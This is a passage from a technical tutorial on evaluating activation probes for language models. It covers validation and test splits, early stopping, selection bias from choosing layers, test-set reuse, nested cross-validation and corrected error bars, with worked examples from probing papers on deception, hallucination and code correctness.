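For example, 600 prompts made from 150 questions in four wordings each, with $r = 0.6$, give about as much information as 214 independent prompts. An error bar computed as if all 600 were independent is too narrow. *Confidently Wrong* avoids this by resampling whole documents to compute its error bars.

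### Dividing 600 examples

Suppose a researcher has 600 independent examples and trains on 360. The other 240 have to serve both for choosing among 32 candidates and for testing the winner. Suppose also that the candidates' true accuracies are normally distributed around 75% with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points, and that their validation errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average is then real, and the expected shortfall is

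$$c_m\,\tau\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $c_m$ is 2.07 for 32 candidates, as in the earlier table. The results, in percentage points, are:

| Validation examples | Test examples | Shortfall | Optimism of the validation score | 95% error bar on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 3.7 | 13.0 | ±5.8 |
| 80 | 160 | 2.9 | 8.5 | ±6.4 |
| 120 | 120 | 2.5 | 6.5 | ±7.3 |
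| 160 | 80 | 2.1 | 5.3 | ±8.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 1.9 | 4.5 | ±12.6 |

Increasing the validation set from 40 to 120 examples improves the probe's accuracy by 1.3 points and widens the error bar by 1.5 points. Increasing it further to 200 adds only 0.6 points of accuracy and widens the error bar by more than 5 points, so an even split is reasonable here. Someone might put more data into validation to get the best possible monitor, or more into testing to publish a measurement.

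When the candidates' errors are correlated, more of the data can go to testing. Errors common to all candidates don't affect their ranking, so at a correlation of 0.8, 40 validation examples choose as well as 200 would with independent errors. Grouped examples make the estimates less precise. If the 120 test prompts in the middle row were 30 questions in four wordings each, with the correlation of 0.6 used above, the error bar would be about ±12 points.

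A probe with thousands of inputs also gets worse when examples are taken from its training set. One remedy is to refit the chosen probe on the training and validation sets together, here 480 examples, before using the test set. The test score then applies to the refitted probe, which differs slightly from the one originally chosen. With far fewer than 600 examples, no single split works well, and nested cross-validation, which uses every example for testing at some point, is better.

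### Stopping training is a choice among epochs

Many probes learn in small steps, with an optimiser adjusting the weights over repeated passes through the training set, called epochs. The fit to the training examples keeps improving, but performance on other examples often peaks and then declines. Early stopping ends training near that peak.

Prechelt's *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998), the classic study of when to stop training, compared 14 stopping rules. Some end training when the validation error has risen a set percentage above its lowest value, others when it has risen several times in a row. Over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slower rules reduced the final error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, point out that Prechelt already distinguished the epoch when training ends from the epoch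 whose weights the researcher keeps.

The most common rule today uses a number called the patience, $T$:

1. Set the lowest validation loss so far to infinity and a counter to zero.
2. Train for one epoch and compute the loss on the validation set.
3. If the loss is a new low, record it, save the weights and reset the counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached $T$, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
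5. Restore the saved weights.

In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), training with a patience of 20 stops at epoch 70 and returns the weights from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues past a temporary rise in loss, stops at epoch 140 and returns the weights from epoch 100, which have a lower loss.

The saved weights come from the epoch with the best validation score, so that score is optimistic for the same reason as the score of the best layer. The effect is smaller because the weights change little from one epoch to the next and the errors are highly correlated. If a probe had a true accuracy of 75% at each of 50 epochs, and the errors of any two epochs had a correlation of 0.95, the best epoch would score about 2 points too high on 100 validation examples.

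Researchers also have to decide which quantity to monitor. Apicella and colleagues tried several on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When training ran to the end and the researcher picked an epoch afterwards, picking by the target measure, such as accuracy, usually did at least as well as picking by a loss. When the same quantity also decided when to stop training, measures like accuracy could do worse. A plausible reason is that accuracy on a small validation set moves in coarse steps. On 100 examples it changes by whole percentage points, so a probe can improve for many epochs without reaching a new best accuracy, and training stops when it hits the patience limit.

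### One validation set, several choices

Researchers typically use a single validation set to decide when to stop training each probe, which layer and seed to choose, and where to set the threshold. Each of these choices fits the same noise. As calculated earlier, the best of 32 independent layers with no signal should score 0.60 on 100 validation examples. If the researcher also picks the best of five seeds and 50 epochs, and seed and epoch each account for 5% of the error variance, the expected best score rises to about 0.64. Tuning the threshold on the same examples would raise it further.

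Using the same validation set to stop training and to compare layers doesn't bias the test score, but it can lead to a worse choice of probe. A layer can win because its probe stopped at an epoch where the validation score was high by chance, and a probe that trains for 200 epochs has more chances of this than one that trains for 20. Dividing the validation set into one part for stopping and another for comparing layers makes the comparison fairer, but each part is smaller and noisier. With 100 validation examples, it is probably better to make fewer choices than to divide the set.

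The threshold is the easiest choice to remove. AUROC doesn't require one. For scores that do, *Grounding Probes* (2026), on detecting hallucinated statements, uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 and notes that tuning the threshold on the test set would give an upper bound.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a stopping epoch for each probe by training all probes for the same number of epochs. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trains every linear probe for exactly 50 epochs. This helps only if the number is fixed in advance, because a researcher who tries 20, 50 and 100 epochs and keeps the best is still selecting a stopping epoch by its results. It also doesn't prevent selection bias in the choice of layer. Reblitz-Richardson picks the peak layer using test-set accuracies, and warns that in a related analysis of a larger model the peak layer varies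 across probe seeds.

For linear probes, running a penalised logistic regression to convergence is usually better than stopping early, since its single solution depends on neither the epoch nor the run seed. The penalty directly limits the weights, which would otherwise grow forever if the probe separated its training set perfectly. Early stopping limits them only indirectly. The researcher still has to set the penalty's strength, but that means choosing among perhaps four values instead of 50 epochs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, copied the strength from an earlier paper on deception probes, so the main choice they had to make using their own data was the layer, which they selected by cross-validated AUROC.

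For probes with hidden layers, *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposes using statistics of the training gradients, which determine each weight update, to decide when to stop. The validation examples can then be used for choosing the layer or for training. The paper reports that the method is viable for both logistic regression and neural networks.

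### Choosing on the test set: the EEG study

Layer-by-layer studies often skip the validation set and report the layer with the highest test score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measured what difference this makes for models of EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The study tested six pretrained models, five public and one the authors' own, and an untrained copy of each. On three benchmarks, it fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every stage of each network, from input to output. Six models, two versions and three benchmarks make 36 cells.

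In each cell, the study found the stage $\hat{s}$ with the best validation score and compared its test score with the best test score at any stage:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

Here $M$ is accuracy for the four-class benchmark (BCI IV 2a) and AUROC for the other two. The gap $\pi$ averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191, as mentioned earlier. In ten cells it was zero to three decimals, mostly because both methods had picked the same stage. The gaps differed greatly between benchmarks:

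| Benchmark | Task | Training / validation / test windows | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 347 / 157 / 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | Four imagined movements | 2,880 / 1,152 / 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | Two imagined movements | 2,080 / 520 / 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Choosing the stage on the test set also changed the answer to whether some intermediate stage holds more readable information than the network's output. The output is one of the stages, so the stage with the best test score can never score below it, and any noise is likely to produce an apparent peak at an intermediate stage. In 9 of the 36 cells, the stage chosen on the test set scored above the output, but the stage chosen on validation scored more than 0.01 below it. In 11 cells, the intermediate stage chosen on validation still scored more than 0.01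 above the output. In the other 16, the two scores were within about 0.01 of each other.

The largest remaining lead was 0.202, for the paper's own model on Lee2019. An untrained copy of that model had a lead of 0.183 on the same benchmark, so nearly all of the lead came from the network's architecture rather than its training.

It would be a mistake to read the average of 0.034 as selection optimism. Let $s^*$ be the stage with the best test score, $\theta_s$ the true score of stage $s$ and $e_s$ its test error. Then

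$$E[\pi] = E[e_{s^*}] + E[\theta_{s^*} - \theta_{\hat{s}}]$$

The term $E[e_{s^*}]$ is the optimism from choosing on the test set. The error of $\hat{s}$ averages zero, so it drops out. The remaining term is the difference in true quality between the two chosen stages, which can be positive or negative. If the validation set is small or unusual, choosing on it gives a worse stage than choosing on the test set, and the gap overstates the optimism. The gap understates the optimism if choosing on the test set gives the worse stage.

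Both terms probably contributed on APAVA. If its 159 test windows were independent, each AUROC would have a standard error of around 0.04, and the best of a dozen equally good stages would score about 0.07 too high. Four cells had larger gaps, of 0.128 or more. But the windows come from only four people, so the real errors are larger, and a stage that suits the people in the validation set may suit these four badly. For LuMamba, the stage chosen on validation scored 0.139 lower on the test set than the output stage, which could also have been chosen. That looks more like a bad choice than the removal of an inflated score, and it leaves open whether a real intermediate peak exists.

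A choice based on 157 windows can be unstable, as happened with another model, LUNA. The study compared the pretrained version with its untrained copy on APAVA in two separate runs. The pretrained version led by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and a different stage was chosen each time. The authors describe the study as exploratory because they introduced the validation rule after seeing the first results.

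### Using the same test set again

The same authors had used Lee2019 to develop their own model, keeping or dropping architecture changes according to probe scores on that benchmark. Their model later ranked first on it, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.570 for the next best. They flag those results because a benchmark used to guide development can no longer be used to test the resulting model. Any test set becomes a validation set once its scores influence what the researcher does next.

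Limited reuse of test data may do little harm. *Grounding Probes* compresses activations to 512 numbers and discloses that this width was chosen by test AUROC. With 2,700 test responses and presumably a short list of widths, the choice probably raised the test AUROC only slightly.

Reusing test examples does more damage when the researcher builds on earlier scores instead of just picking the highest. The best of 100 probes that guess at random should score about 62.5% on 100 balanced test examples, as in the earlier table. If the researcher instead reverses the answers of every probe that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote, the expected accuracy of the vote is about 79% on the same examples and 50% on new ones. After the reversals, each probe agrees with the test labels slightly more often than not, by luck, and voting adds up these small advantages. Combining the best-scoring heads into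 one detector has a similar but less extreme effect if the researcher used the test set to pick the heads.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to answer many such questions from one held-out set. The analyst uses the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the training and held-out scores for each question. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training score, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added. The held-out set stays valid for a very large number of questions as long as only a limited number of them reveal a large difference.

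They demonstrated Thresholdout on random data with 10,000 variables and no relation to the labels. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set to help select variables got a classifier that scored above 60% on that set, though its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst queried the held-out set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of public leaderboards, where competitors submit classifiers and see their scores. Its algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the competitor sees the old best score again. Competitors therefore get no feedback from small lucky gains. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is of the order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples,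 so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

Later evidence from image recognition suggested that reusing test sets had done less harm than these papers warned. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the classifiers kept nearly the same order, and the better ones had, if anything, a larger lead on the new images. If the gains had come from tuning to the old test sets, the latest classifiers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

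Part of the explanation is that image classifiers make the same mistakes far more often than their accuracies alone would imply, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. As with correlated probes, luck therefore inflates the best score less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent.

Probing has some of this protection, since neighbouring layers make similar errors, but it lacks large test sets. ImageNet researchers usually score their models on 50,000 images. For 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, the bound $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$ limits selection optimism to 0.8 points on a test set of that size, but to 15 points on 150 examples. The differences that matter in probing are also smaller relative to the noise, because adjacent layers are often nearly tied, while successive generations of image classifiers were several points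 apart.

Some of the public test sets that probing papers share are smaller still. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on AI Liar, an existing set of 54 examples built from 27 scenarios, and added a second set of 742 because the first was so small. If the 54 examples were independent, a probe with no signal would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.08. If a few research groups each reported their best variant on such a set, the published scores could rise steadily without any probe getting better.

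The protective algorithms don't help much with a test set this small. Thresholdout has to add enough noise to hide the influence of any single example. When one example changes the accuracy by a full percentage point, that much noise would also hide most differences between layers. The Ladder's error bound for 100 submissions and 100 examples, ignoring constants, is 0.45, which is too loose to be useful. The workable policy with a small test set is to follow Baygin and colleagues' recommendation to treat test examples as development data once a score on them has influenced a decision, and to find new examples for the final test.

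## Nested cross-validation when examples are few

Researchers with only 100 or 200 labelled examples often cannot get more, and a test set drawn from so few gives only a rough estimate of a probe's accuracy. If a probe scores 85% on 20 test examples, the 95% error bar is about ±16 points. Cross-validation makes better use of the same data by testing on every example once.

Jalal-Kamali scored his layers this way, with five groups of prompts. In general, if the examples form $k$ groups, called folds, $F_1, \ldots, F_k$, the cross-validated score of a candidate $c$ is the average

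$$CV(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} M\big(\hat f_c^{(-i)}, F_i\big)$$

where $\hat f_c^{(-i)}$ is the probe trained without fold $i$ and $M$ is accuracy or AUROC. All 100 of Jalal-Kamali's prompts contributed to each layer's score, so the error bar on a score near 0.85 is about ±7 points.

### Why the best cross-validated score is too high

Every prediction in cross-validation comes from a probe that never trained on that example, which rules out ordinary overfitting. But if the researcher computes $CV(c)$ for every layer and reports the highest, they are using the same predictions to choose the layer and to score it, so the reported score is biased upward like any selected maximum. For example, if the eleven layers on Jalal-Kamali's plateau were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the peak of 0.866 would be about 2.6 points too high on average.

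Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated data. They created at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features unrelated to class. On each dataset they tuned a classifier that assigns a sample to the nearer class average, kept the setting with the lowest ten-fold cross-validated error, and measured the tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples. The true error was 50%, but the cross-validated error of the chosen setting averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. The bias was somewhat smaller for a support vector machine with two tuned settings, whose cross-validated error averaged 41.7%.

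The 12.2-point gap is about what the earlier formula gives for the best of ten independent candidates on 40 examples. The set-up also resembles a small probing study, which might have 100 prompts with 8,192 activations each.

Varma and Simon point out that cross-validation also has a pessimistic bias. Each probe trains on only part of the data, so it tends to be slightly worse than a probe trained on all of it. This makes the score of a single, fixed candidate a little too low, which can partly cancel the optimism from picking the best candidate. A researcher can't count on the two biases being equal, because the pessimism depends on how much training on the held-out fifth of the data would help, and the optimism depends on how many candidates are nearly tied.

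### Choosing again inside every fold

The remedy is to treat the choice of layer as part of training. An outer loop holds out examples for scoring, and an inner loop makes every choice using only the remaining ones. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that the statistician Stone had already described this procedure, as the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". For a search over layers and penalties it goes like this:

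```
divide the examples into 5 outer folds, keeping related examples together
for each outer fold T:
    D = all examples outside T
    divide D into 5 inner folds, again keeping related examples together
    for each candidate (layer, penalty):
        for each inner fold V:
            fit the scaling and the probe on D without V
            score the probe on V
        average the 5 inner scores
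    winner = the candidate with the highest average
    refit the scaling and the winner's probe on all of D
    score that probe once on T
report the average of the 5 outer scores
```

Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as $K_o(K_i m + 1)$ for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ candidates. A search over 32 layers and 5 penalties has 160 candidates. With five outer and five inner folds, each outer fold requires 800 inner fits and one refit, for a total of 4,005. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same candidates requires 800. The language model runs only once per example because the researcher stores the activations. At one second per fit, the 4,005 fits take a little over an hour on one processor. A search over 1,024 heads with the same penalties would require 128,005 fits, or about a day and a half.

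To get the final probe, the researcher runs the inner procedure once more on all the examples, which takes another 801 fits, and keeps the winner. This probe is not one of the five scored in the outer loop.

### A score for the procedure

The selected layer may differ across the five outer folds, so their average score measures the whole procedure of selecting a layer and penalty and then training a probe, not the probe at any one layer. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about ordinary cross-validation, whose error estimate describes an algorithm for building models rather than a specific model. A correct report would read "choosing among 20 layers by five-fold cross-validation gives probes with an average accuracy of 83%". It would be wrong to report that "the layer 40 probe has an accuracy of 83%",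 even if layer 40 was selected in most of the folds.

Some statisticians find such an average hard to interpret. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats nested cross-validation as acceptable for tuning a classifier's settings, but describes "substantial interpretation problems" when the inner loop also chooses between different kinds of classifier. Choosing between layers probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so an average over layers 29 to 31 is easy to interpret, unlike one over layers 5 and 60. This hardly matters to someone building a monitor, who needs to know how well the finished probe will work.

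Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on the same kind of data, with an outer loop that left out one sample at a time. On the no-signal data, the estimated error averaged 54.2% against a true error of 50.0%. On data where ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, the estimate was 35.3% against 32.0%. They attribute the remaining overestimation to training with 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the no-signal result, since without a signal the true error is 50% at any training size. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves its class in the minority, so a classifier that leans towards the larger class misclassifies that sample more than half the time. Using five or ten outer folds with the same class proportions in each avoids most of this problem.

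*RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), which presents a software package that runs nested cross-validation on small scientific datasets, cites work by Vabalas and colleagues, who found that nesting removes the inflation but makes the score noisier. In their analysis, the inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Many probing studies have samples of this size.

### Real data and milder bias

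Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found much smaller effects on real data. On 13 benchmark problems, they tuned a classifier's two settings either once on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation, or separately inside each fold. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on every problem, by 0.28 percentage points on average. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points, with the largest on a breast cancer dataset where the error rate rose from 26.3% to 27.5% once the tuning moved inside the folds.

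Most of Cawley and Talbot's benchmarks had several hundred examples or more, and all had some signal. The candidates' errors were also highly correlated, because nearby values of a smooth setting give nearly the same classifier. Varma and Simon used 40 samples with no signal, which is close to the worst case. Probing studies lie between the two, and a search over a few neighbouring layers with 500 examples should behave more like Cawley and Talbot's benchmarks.

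Even a small bias can change which method looks best. Researchers using these benchmarks usually tuned the settings on the first five of 100 random splits, then used the median of the five results for every split. When Cawley and Talbot tuned inside each split instead, three classifiers performed about equally well. When they used the median settings for one of the three, it scored significantly better than the other two. They also found that the median method most favours the least reliable ways of choosing settings, because the median of five choices is less erratic than a single choice.

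This bias remained even with enough artificial data to keep every test example out of tuning. The median of five choices is better than a typical single choice, so the score describes a procedure with access to five times the data. In probing, a researcher could make the same mistake by running nested cross-validation, fixing the layer that is chosen most often, and scoring it again on the same splits.

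### Cheaper corrections

Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed a correction in 2009 that needs no further training. In *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, they estimate the optimism from the scores in the individual folds. Let $M_i(c)$ be the score of candidate $c$ in fold $i$, and $\hat c$ the candidate with the best average. For scores where higher is better, the estimated optimism is

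$$\hat b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\max_c M_i(c) - M_i(\hat c)\Big]$$

and the corrected score is $CV(\hat c) - \hat b$. Suppose layer A scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.75 in five folds, and layer B scores 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80. Layer A wins with an average of 0.77. The better score in each fold averages 0.80, so the estimated optimism is 0.03 and the corrected score is 0.74.

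In this example the corrected score is below the average of either layer, and the correction tends to overshoot when candidates are equally good. A fold has $n/k$ examples, so the noise in its scores is $\sqrt{k}$ times larger than in the full average. With equally good candidates, the expected value of $\hat b$ is therefore $\sqrt{k} - 1$ times the true optimism. This factor is 1.24 for five folds and 2.16 for ten, so five folds are a reasonable choice for this method, but ten would overcorrect badly.

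Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis took a different approach in 2018, in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-Sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. Ordinary cross-validation leaves the researcher with a table of held-out predictions that has one row per example and one column per candidate. Their method repeats the selection on random versions of this table:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. On average this leaves out about 37% of the examples.
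2. Find the candidate with the best score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that candidate on the rows left out.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

For the search above, this takes 800 fits instead of 4,005, and the spread of the repeated scores also gives a confidence interval. The three authors report less bias and variance than with the alternatives they tried, including nested cross-validation. If the data contain related examples, the researcher has to draw whole groups instead of single rows. AUROC also needs care, because the table mixes predictions from five separately trained probes, and one probe's scores may be higher than another's.

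For linear probes on a few hundred examples, full nested cross-validation usually takes little enough compute that neither shortcut is necessary. The bootstrap method is more useful for searches over every head, or for hidden-layer probes that take minutes to train.

### Predicting whether code will work

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) carried out the full nested procedure on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. The model attempted 444 programming tasks, and its first attempt passed the tests on 178 and failed on 266. The probe used the 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether that attempt would pass.

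Di Cicco compared 40 candidates, combining layers 29 to 36 with five penalty strengths. He split the tasks at random 50 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Within each training part, he chose the layer and penalty together by five-fold cross-validation, refitted the winner and scored it once on the test part. He fitted the scaling and a step that compresses the activations on training data only. The whole procedure takes 10,050 fits.

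The average test AUROC was 0.881. Because long prompts tend to come with hard tasks, Di Cicco also trained a classifier on prompt length alone, which reached 0.657. When he removed from the activations everything that prompt length could linearly predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

The inner loop was far from unanimous about the layer. The cross-validated scores in the table come from a separate run over the layers.

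| Layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Times chosen, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.877 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.878 | 16 |
| 31 | 0.876 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.877 | 8 |
| 34 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 35 | 0.873 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 2 |

Layer 30 was selected most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and the scores of the best and worst layers differ by 0.005. With scores this close, 0.881 can only describe the layer-selection procedure, not any single layer.

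Nesting made almost no difference to the score. The best layer's ordinary cross-validated AUROC was 0.878, slightly below the nested figure, probably because the probes in the outer loop trained on more tasks. A difference this small is expected with eight neighbouring layers, since picking the best adds only about 0.006 if their errors have a correlation of 0.95. But a researcher would have had to run the nested version to be certain of this.

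A score free of selection bias also applies only to the sites that were searched. Di Cicco recorded only the upper layers because earlier work had found that such information becomes easier to read with depth. The scores peaked near the lower end of that range, so a layer below 29 might do as well or better.

### An error bar from fifty overlapping splits

Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 and calls this a 95% confidence interval. He doesn't give the formula, but the size of the interval suggests he divided the standard deviation across splits by $\sqrt{50}$, as one would for 50 independent measurements. The standard deviation would then be about 0.029, which is plausible for test sets of 89 tasks.

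The 50 splits aren't independent, because they all draw on the same 444 tasks. Each task appears in about ten of the test sets, and any two training sets share most of their tasks. If these 444 tasks happen to be easier to predict than others of their kind, all 50 scores will be too high. Adding splits averages out the variation from how the tasks are divided, but not the variation from which tasks were sampled. With 5,000 splits, the same calculation would give ±0.0008, even though the tasks would be the same.

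A rough check is to ask how precise an AUROC from 444 independent tasks can be. Hanley and McNeil published an approximation in 1982 that needs only the AUROC $A$ and the numbers of positive and negative examples, $n_+$ and $n_-$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ n_-}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positives both score above a random negative, and $Q_2$ the probability that one positive scores above two negatives. For $A = 0.881$, 178 passes and 266 failures, the standard error is 0.018, so the 95% interval is about ±0.035. That is more than four times as wide as the stated one. The formula treats the probe as fixed, so it leaves out any variation that comes from training on a different sample of tasks.

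Nadeau and Bengio dealt with overlapping splits directly in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, published in 2003. Suppose each of $J$ split scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however many splits there are. The variance $S^2$ that a researcher observes between the splits has an expected value of only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, because the shared part of the error doesn't show up as a difference between them. Expressed in terms of $S^2$, the variance of the average is

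$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)S^2$$

The splits themselves give no estimate of $\rho$. Nadeau and Bengio suggest using the share of the data that goes into each test set, which is also the share of one random test set that another contains on average. The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ then becomes the ratio of test to training examples:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2$$

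For 50 splits into 80% training and 20% test data, the bracket is 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, compared with 0.02 for independent splits. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{13.5}$, or 3.7, from ±0.008 to ±0.029. This is close to the ±0.035 from Hanley and McNeil's formula, although the two calculations start from different information. The choice of $\rho$ is a rule of thumb that ignores the effect of shared training data, so the interval probably can't be stated more precisely than ±0.03.

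Di Cicco's main conclusion still holds with the wider error bars. The same factor turns ±0.010 into ±0.037 for the probe without prompt length, which scored 0.842, and ±0.014 into ±0.051 for the classifier that uses only prompt length, which scored 0.657. These scores are still far apart. The 0.039 difference between the full probe and the one without prompt length is harder to judge because their corrected intervals overlap. Both probes used the same splits, so the right test takes the difference in each split and applies the correction to the variance of those differences. Nadeau and Bengio developed their method for this kind of comparison.

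### Checking for bias against the wrong baseline

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used nested cross-validation for a different purpose, to check whether their ordinary scores were inflated. They trained probes on 11 language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For many of these probes, they first compressed the activations to a few dimensions with partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most with the label. Probes on each model's best layer had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97.

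Cho and colleagues ran the check on two models and concluded that their scores are unbiased:

| Model | Nested | Standard, 8 dimensions | Standard minus nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 ± 0.040 | 0.910 ± 0.039 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 ± 0.048 | 0.761 ± 0.053 | −0.026 |

The standard column fixes the number of dimensions at 8 instead of picking the best, so it can't show selection optimism. On GPT-2-Large, 8 was a poor choice and the inner loop picked a better number, which explains why the nested score was higher. The negative difference mainly shows that tuning helped, although Cho and colleagues read it as a sign that standard cross-validation is conservative.

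The paper also reports scores for 1, 5 and 8 dimensions, which allow a fairer comparison. The scores at 8 dimensions match those in the table above, so the set-up was presumably the same. Of the three, 5 dimensions scores best for both models, with 0.916 for Qwen2-7B and 0.786 for GPT-2-Large. The first is 0.011 above the model's nested score and the second is 0.002 below. The nested search covered ten numbers of dimensions, so the best of all ten might score a little higher.

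The scores vary too much between folds for differences this small to be informative, so the check can't distinguish a bias of 0.01 from no bias. A standard deviation of 0.04 over five folds corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.018. If both methods used the same outer folds, much of that noise would cancel in the difference, but Cho and colleagues don't report the difference for each fold.

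The inner loop also seems to have left out the choice of layer. The main text says it selects "layer/dimension", but the detailed protocol in the appendix lists only numbers of dimensions to search and describes the loop as choosing the dimension. The layer matters more than the dimension in the paper's results. On one model, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across layers at a fixed dimension, and only from 0.86 to 0.92 across dimensions at the best layer. The paper chose each model's layer by its average score on the held-out folds and argues that this prevents leakage because it doesn't use training scores, but picking the best of 28 or 36 held-out scores still introduces selection bias.

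The missing optimism is probably small. If half a dozen layers near the peak are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, picking the best adds about 0.01 to the score at the standard error above, which wouldn't change any conclusion drawn from scores between 0.80 and 0.97. The comparison does show that tuning the number of dimensions on these two models gives scores within about 0.03 of fixing it at 8.

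A direct test would subtract a nested score, with the layer and number of dimensions both chosen in the inner loop, from the highest ordinary score over all layers and numbers of dimensions. For Qwen2-7B, with 28 layers, ten numbers of dimensions, three inner folds and five outer folds, that requires 4,205 fits on stored activations. The inner folds should also keep both answers to a question in the same fold, as the outer folds already did.

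## Using several random seeds

Nested cross-validation can cover the choice of a seed just as it covers the choice of a layer. But a researcher who trains a probe with ten seeds can also average the ten scores or combine the ten probes into one detector, instead of choosing one. Which option makes sense depends on what the seed changes, and researchers use "seed" for several different things.

### What a seed can change

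| The seed sets | Changes a converged logistic regression? | Changes the scoring examples? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's initial weights | No | No |
| The order of the training batches | No | No |
| The division into training, validation and test sets | Yes | Yes |
| The words a language model samples in its answers | Yes | Same questions, new answers |
| The passages and disturbances made for an experiment | Yes | Yes |

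A run seed controls the first two rows, and a split seed controls the third. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the fourth when they ran each language model 20 times on the same mathematics questions. Each such seed gives new inputs, and sometimes new labels, to a probe that reads the activations of sampled answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used seeds of the kind in the last row, which pick the passages a model reads and the vectors the researchers add to its activations.

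Different sources of randomness in neural network training cause about the same amount of variation in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source its own seed, then varied one seed over 100 training runs while holding the others fixed. Their network classified images with about 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when the only variation came from cuDNN, a software library whose fast operations give slightly inconsistent results. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had nearly the same effect.

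A published seed is not always enough to reproduce a neural probe exactly, because seeds do not control the inconsistencies in cuDNN. Researchers have to switch these off instead, which reduces speed by about 15%.

### When the run seed makes no difference

A penalised logistic regression looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$J(w,b) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

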